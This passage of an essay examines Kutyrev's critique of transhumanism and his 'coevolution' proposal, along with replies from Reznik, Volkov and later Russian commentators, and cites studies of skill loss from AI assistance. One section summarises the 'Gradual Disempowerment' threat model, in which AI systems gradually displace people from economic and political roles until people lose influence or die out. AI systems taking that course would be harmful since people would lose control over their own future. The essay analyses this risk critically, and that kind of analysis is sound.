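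Her lack of memory is exactly what Kutyrev predicts. Whether she also lacks judgement depends on how she spent the afternoon. A programmer who had read the code and questioned the agent's choices would now have a fair idea where to look. She has not lost her will, since she still wants the patients to get their appointments and lacks only the means. Her will is more likely to weaken while the connection works, for instance if she gets used to accepting every feature the agent suggests. Kutyrev's test of disconnecting her would not reveal that.

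*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that outside aids can be part of a mind. It imagines Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory, and concludes that the notebook holds some of his beliefs. On this view, taking it away would injure Otto, but would not show that he had never known anything. Kutyrev's best reply is to ask, in passing, whether the results a connected person gets are really that person's own. Otto chose his entries and accepted them when he wrote them down, but the programmer has never seen most of the code, so the argument works better for her own notes than for the agent.

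Recent studies support a narrower version of Kutyrev's claim. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without one. Among those with the assistant, the programmers who asked it for explanations did much better than those who just had it write the code. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly a thousand Turkish pupils practising mathematics. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

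Experienced people can lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

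All three studies concern particular skills, and none measured the will or the general ability to think. The first two also suggest that much depends on how people design and use the system, which leaves more room for choice than Kutyrev's account allows.

### Three meanings of the end of man

Kutyrev writes of degeneration, death and the end of the world as if they were one event. He has at least three different outcomes in mind:

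| What ends | What that would look like | Which of his claims support it |
|---|---|---|
| The biological species | Nobody is alive | The artificial environment crowds out living things |
| Human agency | People are alive but no longer set purposes or act on them | Machines take over mental work; people become consumers; connected minds weaken |
| The human kind | Successors exist but are no longer human | People merge with machines |

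Most of the 2017 argument and all of the argument about extended consciousness concern agency. Losing agency could make the other outcomes more likely, because people who no longer directed technology could not stop it from ruining the planet or refuse implants that everyone around them had accepted. But either outcome could also happen without that loss, since a pandemic could kill people who were still fully in charge of their machines, and a person might choose an implant after careful thought.

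In one passage Kutyrev does separate the outcomes. He says that a posthuman civilisation need not be without people, at least for the present, and describes it as a world that people made and in which they are now only an element, which is a loss of agency. A few pages earlier he had called the merger with networks "our death".

The same confusion affects his most striking quotation, a forecast that *Homo sapiens* will cease to exist by 2100 because it will have modified itself with artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Taken literally, the forecast describes humans changing into another kind of being, but in the dialogue with Reznik, Kutyrev treats it as proof that humanity is committing slow suicide.

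The origin of the forecast is uncertain. Kutyrev credited it to the manifesto of the Russia 2045 movement in 2017 and to a "Manifesto of transhumanism" in 2021. His 2017 footnote leads to a discussion thread on the social network VKontakte, and the conference version quotes the 2045 manifesto without the forecast. The forecast may come from Harari. ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity* reports that Harari argues in *Sapiens* that the species will die out in the next century through human choice, not machine intelligence. The line about computer games in Kutyrev's article also resembles Harari. These similarities make it plausible that Kutyrev borrowed the forecast second-hand, but they don't prove it, and the forecast is weak evidence of what organised transhumanists want.

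### Comparison with gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues describe a similar process in the language of AI safety research. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures needed people to create and pass on ideas. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose their leverage. Firms and states that keep humans involved fall behind those that don't, and as people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in the others. Even if no machine rebels and nobody plans it, the process could leave people permanently without influence or even lead to their extinction.

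Kutyrev had also rejected the idea of an open conflict. He thought the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, writing in the early twentieth century, had foreseen the present remarkably well but was wrong to expect a "terrible struggle" between the person and technical civilisation. Kutyrev wrote that there was no struggle and that humanity was degenerating without noticing. Nothing suggests that his work influenced Kulveit and colleagues.

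The two accounts differ over why the loss of work matters. Kutyrev thinks it spoils people by leaving them nothing to strive for, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that it weakens people's bargaining position, whatever their state of mind. The second account is stronger because it explains why an economy that had supported idle consumers might stop serving them, which Kutyrev only asserts. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because rulers who don't depend on taxpayers have often felt free to ignore them.

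People who kept their votes and their legal ownership of the machines could live well on the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these rights would last once their holders were no longer needed. If they are right, Danaher's contented players would be as vulnerable as Kutyrev's idle consumers, however rich and purposeful their games.

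## Coevolution instead of merger: his proposal and the replies, 2020 to 2026

Kutyrev set out his alternative in *Humanity and Technos* (2020), subtitled "the philosophy of coevolution". He wrote it with V. V. Slyusarev and T. M. Khusyainov, graduate students in his department, and said he could not have managed its new topics alone. He restated the book's central choice in his 2021 dialogue with Reznik. People can either converge with technology, which for him means merging with it until they dissolve, or coevolve with it and remain subjects, who set their own purposes. He thought the mainstream had taken the first path and that transhumanists were putting it into practice.

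### Coevolution and parallel evolution

In biology, coevolution is the process by which two species shape each other's development, as bees and flowering plants do. In the late Soviet period the mathematician Nikita Moiseev applied the word to humanity and the biosphere. Igor Tyapin (2021), reviewing the book in *Парадигма творческого антропоконсерватизма* ("The Paradigm of Creative Anthropoconservatism"), traces Kutyrev's version to his disputes with Moiseev in the late 1980s. Thirty years later Kutyrev applied the idea to humanity and its machines.

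In *Технонаука, человечество и человек* ("Technoscience, Humanity and Man"), Volkov (2022) says the book's main idea is that convergence and coevolution are incompatible. The mitochondria in human cells are a counterexample. They descend from bacteria that lived inside larger cells and coevolved with them until neither could live alone. Coevolving partners also change, sometimes beyond recognition. Kutyrev uses the word for a relationship in which neither partner absorbs the other, but coevolution does not by itself ensure this.

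In Volkov's reconstruction, the book also argues that people made tools to compensate for their weaknesses and thereby handed over part of their own evolution. They became better adapted and less beastly, but also less individual, while technology went on developing in their place. Human and technological development continue in parallel until technology equals its creators, a point that Kutyrev and his co-authors consider logically inevitable. The human species then declines, and technology manages the world of things.

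Volkov finds the evidence for two separate lines of evolution too slight, since it consists only of modern people's physical weakness and poor immunity. The supposed moment when machines draw level with people may not exist either, because machines overtook people at arithmetic long before chess, and at chess long before they could write programs. Equal ability would also not put machines in control, just as employees who are cleverer than the owner of their firm do not control it. To show that equal ability would lead to rule by machines, Kutyrev needs to explain how people would lose the power to decide. Kulveit and colleagues later gave such an explanation.

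His idea of convergence is more convincing where it involves no implants. Tyapin quotes a passage about how tests, templates and ratings are displacing judgement in schools. According to the book, this happens because people connected to computers have to think in the computers' language, and computers can process only what someone has formalised. Schools ranked pupils by number long before computers, so this can't be the whole cause. But it gives a practical test of whether a partnership is going wrong, which is whether people are adapting to the computers rather than the reverse.

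### What he would do

"Controlled development" had meant screening innovations before introducing them. In his 2017 article Kutyrev added that the pace and character of change must not exceed people's ability to adapt. His slogan was "Backwardness, backwardness and once more backwardness", adapted from Lenin's call to study, study and study. The slogan is also a pun, because the Russian *отсталость* (backwardness) without its first *т* suggests remaining.

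A limit on pace alone would not protect what Kutyrev wants to protect. If each generation accepted one more implant and had thirty years to get used to it, nobody would have to adapt too fast, but people would still end up merged with their machines. Preventing that depends mainly on the limit on what kinds of change are allowed. A slower pace still helps, because people can see what one change has done before they accept the next.

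In the dialogue, Kutyrev asks philosophers to help design "humanitarian filters" and restrictions for new technologies. He says philosophers now only "accompany" innovations, which usually means justifying them. Medicine already has a similar filter, because a company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. But drug regulators look for harm to patients, which doctors can count. Kutyrev wants to filter out technologies that harm humanity as such, and he doesn't say what would count as evidence of that harm or who could refuse permission. He also doesn't say what a country should do when its rivals drop the filter, although he had told Nilogov that the world was in a technology race.

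The philosophical part of the proposal is "polyontism" (полионтизм), the recognition that many worlds exist or could exist and that they can develop side by side. Kutyrev gives priority to "our realisation", the world in which human beings live. Reznik replied that he had long said much the same. But Reznik's term, "pluriversality", covers worlds of equal value, and if a machine world had equal value, people could not restrict it simply for their own sake.

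Kutyrev's reason for the priority comes from Spinoza, who taught that everything strives to go on being what it is. A stone should remain a stone, a tiger a tiger and a human being a human being. This gives people a reason to take their own side, but it would give an artificial mind the same reason unless Kutyrev could show that such a mind is not a form of being. By calling it "dead", he assumes that it is not one without showing why.

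In 2017 Kutyrev treated coevolution as a fallback. If artificial minds proved unavoidable, he wrote, people should call them an evil and look for a way to live beside them without losing themselves. He also noted that Heidegger had looked to catastrophes to bring humanity to its senses, and he hoped that the coming ones would be "medium" in size. By 2020 coevolution had become his programme, and he had added a goal for humanity, which was to preserve men and women as such and the birth of children from their union. Volkov replied that hardly anyone of sound mind opposes contact between the sexes, and asked why the goal left out the global problems that the book describes at length.

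### Repair and extension

Reznik, who rejected cyborgs, asked why doctors should not grow new organs to prolong life. Kutyrev answered that this would be "repair", which he accepted. People had accused him of opposing even false teeth, yet he had a metal pin in his right arm after falling from a bunk on a train. He said the pin had restored the arm and left him the same man. He did not want an extra jaw or a chip, because the next chip might go into the brain and "extend" its owner so far that he would no longer want to talk to Kutyrev. He admitted that the boundaries were "very thin" but insisted that they existed and that human identity marked them.

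"Whole again" can mean two things, what this person had before or what is normal for human beings. They often give different answers:

| Treatment | Does it restore what the person had? | Does it bring the person to the human norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Pin in a broken arm | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine for a healthy child | No, it adds protection | It goes further; most people would gain this immunity only by falling ill |
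| Cochlear implant for an adult who has lost her hearing | Yes | Yes |
| Cochlear implant for a child born deaf | No | Yes |
| Memory implant for a patient with dementia | Yes | Yes |
| Memory implant giving a woman of eighty the memory she had at thirty | Yes | It goes further, for her age |
| Memory implant for a healthy student | No | No |

A cochlear implant sends electrical signals straight to the hearing nerve, so if Kutyrev accepts it as repair, he can't object to all electronics in the nervous system. The case of the woman of eighty is harder for him, because if doctors may always return people to an earlier state, they may do so repeatedly, and repair then leads to the very long life that he opposed.

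He did not apply his own test to vaccines. In the dialogue he attacked the industry of vaccinating "everyone against everything", said that it provoked the immune system to attack the body, and linked the pandemic to thoughtless innovation. He gave no evidence. Vaccines occasionally trigger autoimmune reactions, but they have prevented far more illness than they have caused. A vaccinated child is as human as before, so vaccines easily pass if the test is identity. But the student with the memory implant might pass too, since she would keep her body, her family and her fear of death.

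His remark about the man who would no longer talk to him suggests a better test. A pin or a hearing implant helps someone rejoin ordinary company, while a powerful brain chip might cut its owner off from it. By this test, the harm depends largely on who has the device. Literacy once divided people in a similar way, and the remedy was to teach everyone to read. Kutyrev would not have accepted chips for everyone, so he still needed an argument from identity, but he did not say which changes destroy identity.

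Other Russian philosophers have treated the line as real but movable. Yuri Loskutov (2025), in *Трансгуманизм против гуманизма* ("Transhumanism versus Humanism"), follows the bioethicist Boris Yudin, who distinguished therapy that restores human nature from enhancement that transforms it, but allowed that each can be understood as the other. Kutyrev had attributed the attendance of Yudin and other scholars at transhumanist conferences to official pressure. Loskutov also quotes a 2013 article in which Yudin says that transhumanism goes beyond humanism and is not a humanist worldview, a view Kutyrev shared.

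### Reznik's replies

The dialogue grew out of a disagreement over Reznik's *Phenomenology of the Human Being*. In a review, Kutyrev argued that the book's plan for people to "project" themselves led towards transhumanism, whatever Reznik intended. Reznik, the journal's chief editor, published the review unchanged. He later moved to what he called an ecological approach. Kutyrev confessed to a "small vain suspicion" that his review had contributed to the change, but Reznik did not confirm this.

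Reznik disagreed with Kutyrev mainly about the Other. Kutyrev treats it as a threat from outside, but Reznik thought it could also be whatever a person has not yet brought out in himself, and so a source of creativity and renewal. When Reznik asked whether he had considered separating these meanings, Kutyrev replied, "I haven't." He said that a word's meaning depends on the objective course of events, and that at present the Other is above all Technos. Kutyrev may define his term as he likes, but then he cannot use it against novelty in general, which includes things like a new poem or a new friendship.

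Reznik also found this way of thinking too centred on human beings. He said that people share their home with other creatures and that domestic animals help to make us human. Kutyrev denied this and said he fully agreed about ecology. The two men differ less here than Reznik supposed, because the Other that Kutyrev fears does not include nature or living things. But by giving priority to the human world, Kutyrev leaves open how much room people owe to other species when interests clash.

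Finally, Reznik thought that Kutyrev exaggerated. He said that life rarely goes to extremes and expected something between an ecological paradise and a technocratic hell, perhaps an "Ecotechnos". Kutyrev compared such compromises to keeping wolves and sheep in one flock, where the wolves stay fed and the sheep grow fewer. An outcome isn't more likely just because it lies between two extremes, and Kutyrev's comparison isn't evidence against it. Neither man offered evidence about how fast technology was displacing natural life.

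Reznik required an "extended" human being to preserve life, improve the survival of *Homo sapiens*, develop creative abilities and leave room for other living things. Kutyrev welcomed the intentions but said that, given what laboratories were doing, they amounted to "pure transhumanism". He feared that each small change in vocabulary would make the next step acceptable. That can happen, but the same objection applies to the word "repair", which a clinic could stretch to cover almost anything it sold.

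### Volkov's objections

Volkov accuses the book of contradicting itself. It equates the history of technology with the history of culture, which makes machines products of culture that depend on people, yet it also treats them as an independent form of being that evolves by itself. He explains this apparent independence as alienation. Users experience a machine as having a will of its own because so many intermediaries stand between them and the people who designed and programmed it.

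Kutyrev had already given a possible answer in 2017, when he wrote that the posthuman world is becoming independent of its maker, even though people keep making it. The two claims are consistent, because people can make something they don't control. They made languages and markets, for example, but no one can decide what a word will mean or what bread will cost next year.

The answer proves less than Kutyrev needs. No single speaker controls a language, but it would die with its last speaker, and machines too still need people to build power stations and chip factories. Volkov is right about that dependence, and right that apparent autonomy can hide a manufacturer's responsibility. His claim that technology will always depend on those who program it is less convincing now that AI agents do much of the programming. Whether technology becomes independent depends on how many such tasks people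 hand over, not on the definition of an artefact.

Volkov's other main objection is to the book's politics. The book recommends "left conservatism", by which it means classical Marxism without its official Soviet form or later "creative development". Its model is Mikhail Lifshitz, a Soviet philosopher who defended realism in art against modernism and held that knowledge reflects a world independent of the mind. Volkov replies that Marxism is dialectical and revolutionary, and that Lifshitz himself thought realism gives rise to an opposite tendency, the creation of a separate reality within us.

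The label is misleading as a reading of Marx, who wanted workers to take over the machines and expected industry to make a freer life possible. Kutyrev can still borrow Marx's habit of explaining ideas by the conditions in which they arise, and his complaint that factories turn workers into appendages of machinery, without sharing his hope of revolution. The case for coevolution would be just as strong without the label.

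### The Russian debate in 2025 and 2026

Tyapin's review of the book was the warmest. He calls Kutyrev one of today's outstanding thinkers and names his position "creative anthropoconservatism", a philosophy that would heal people and develop their natural potential. This description highlights Kutyrev's belief that moral and spiritual growth has no upper limit, which critics who call him "backward" miss. Tyapin also praises the book for showing how to use artificial intelligence to preserve human identity, but gives no example. He adds his own political charge that excitement about new technologies distracts people from how rich countries exploit poor ones.

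By 2025 many Russian philosophers opposed transhumanism, but rarely on Kutyrev's grounds. Loskutov, one author who draws on Kutyrev, quotes his call to fight for "the human dimension of the world" by managing the artificial environment even more than the natural one. But Loskutov blames capitalism, which leads people to see themselves as things. He regards moderate transhumanists as humanists who don't need the label "transhumanist", and he wants better preventive medicine. He also defends the human-centred outlook that Reznik had criticised.

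Like Kutyrev, Sergei Ableev and Svetlana Kuzminskaya reject the merger of people with machines in *Технотронный человек* ("Technotronic Man", 2026), but they do so in the name of Russian cosmism, the tradition Kutyrev had spent decades attacking. They see the human being as unfinished and believe it may rise to a higher form through natural and spiritual evolution. A conservative who wants people to stay as they are could hardly accept that goal. They do not cite Kutyrev.

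Coevolution has meanwhile acquired a meaning nearly opposite to Kutyrev's. Marinosyan (2025) introduces an issue of the journal *Философские науки* ("Philosophical Sciences") with *Сохранение человека в эпоху глобальных угроз* ("Preserving the Human Being in an Age of Global Threats"). He expects "technosubjects" to surpass people soon and wants designers to build humanist principles into the machines' "character" while people still have the advantage. People and machines would then live as equals in a common home. This is more concrete than anything in Kutyrev's proposal, but it gives machines the standing Kutyrev reserved for people. According to Marinosyan, another contributor to the issue, A. A. Gribkov, wants an absolute ban on making artificial intelligence a subject.

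On 25 June 2026 Valery Zorkin, chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, took up the subject in a lecture at the St Petersburg International Legal Forum. The news service Vesti quoted him as calling any attempt to create a "posthuman" an "unconditional and comprehensive threat" to the constitutional order and to humanity's future. He said that human imperfection and mortality were not "bugs" but conditions of freedom, dignity, law and morality. In the published text of the lecture he warned of biotechnological inequality greater than the old inequalities of race and class. According to the St Petersburg channel Piter.TV, he asked for legal "red lines" in the form of absolute bans on technological dehumanisation.

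This sounds very like Kutyrev, but Vesti's report does not mention him, and no source shows that Zorkin drew on his work. The argument from equality has other well-known sources. Loskutov cites Francis Fukuyama, who asked what would become of equal rights if biotechnology bred some people with saddles on their backs and others with spurs. The argument also leads to a different conclusion from Kutyrev's, because an enhancement that everyone received would leave people equal. Zorkin needs his second argument, from dignity and mortality, to oppose such an enhancement.

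His position also depends on distinguishing repair from extension. RIA Novosti reported his view that gene editing undermines constitutional equality unless it serves to treat people. The lecture has no legal force, but if legislators wrote this view into law, judges would have to decide whether protecting a healthy embryo from a later disease counts as treatment. Kutyrev faces the same difficulty with vaccines.

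A week later Valery Fadeev, head of the presidential human rights council, presented a report on dehumanisation in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. He warned, in the words of *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, that the Last Judgement would begin with people's "quiet transformation" into an object of management. In October President Vladimir Putin said, according to RIA Novosti, that technological change was already affecting humanity's biological nature. None of this amounts to controlled development. The newspaper's account of Fadeev's report lists military success among the obvious advantages of the new technologies, and a state that wants this advantage has a strong reason not to be the first to slow down.
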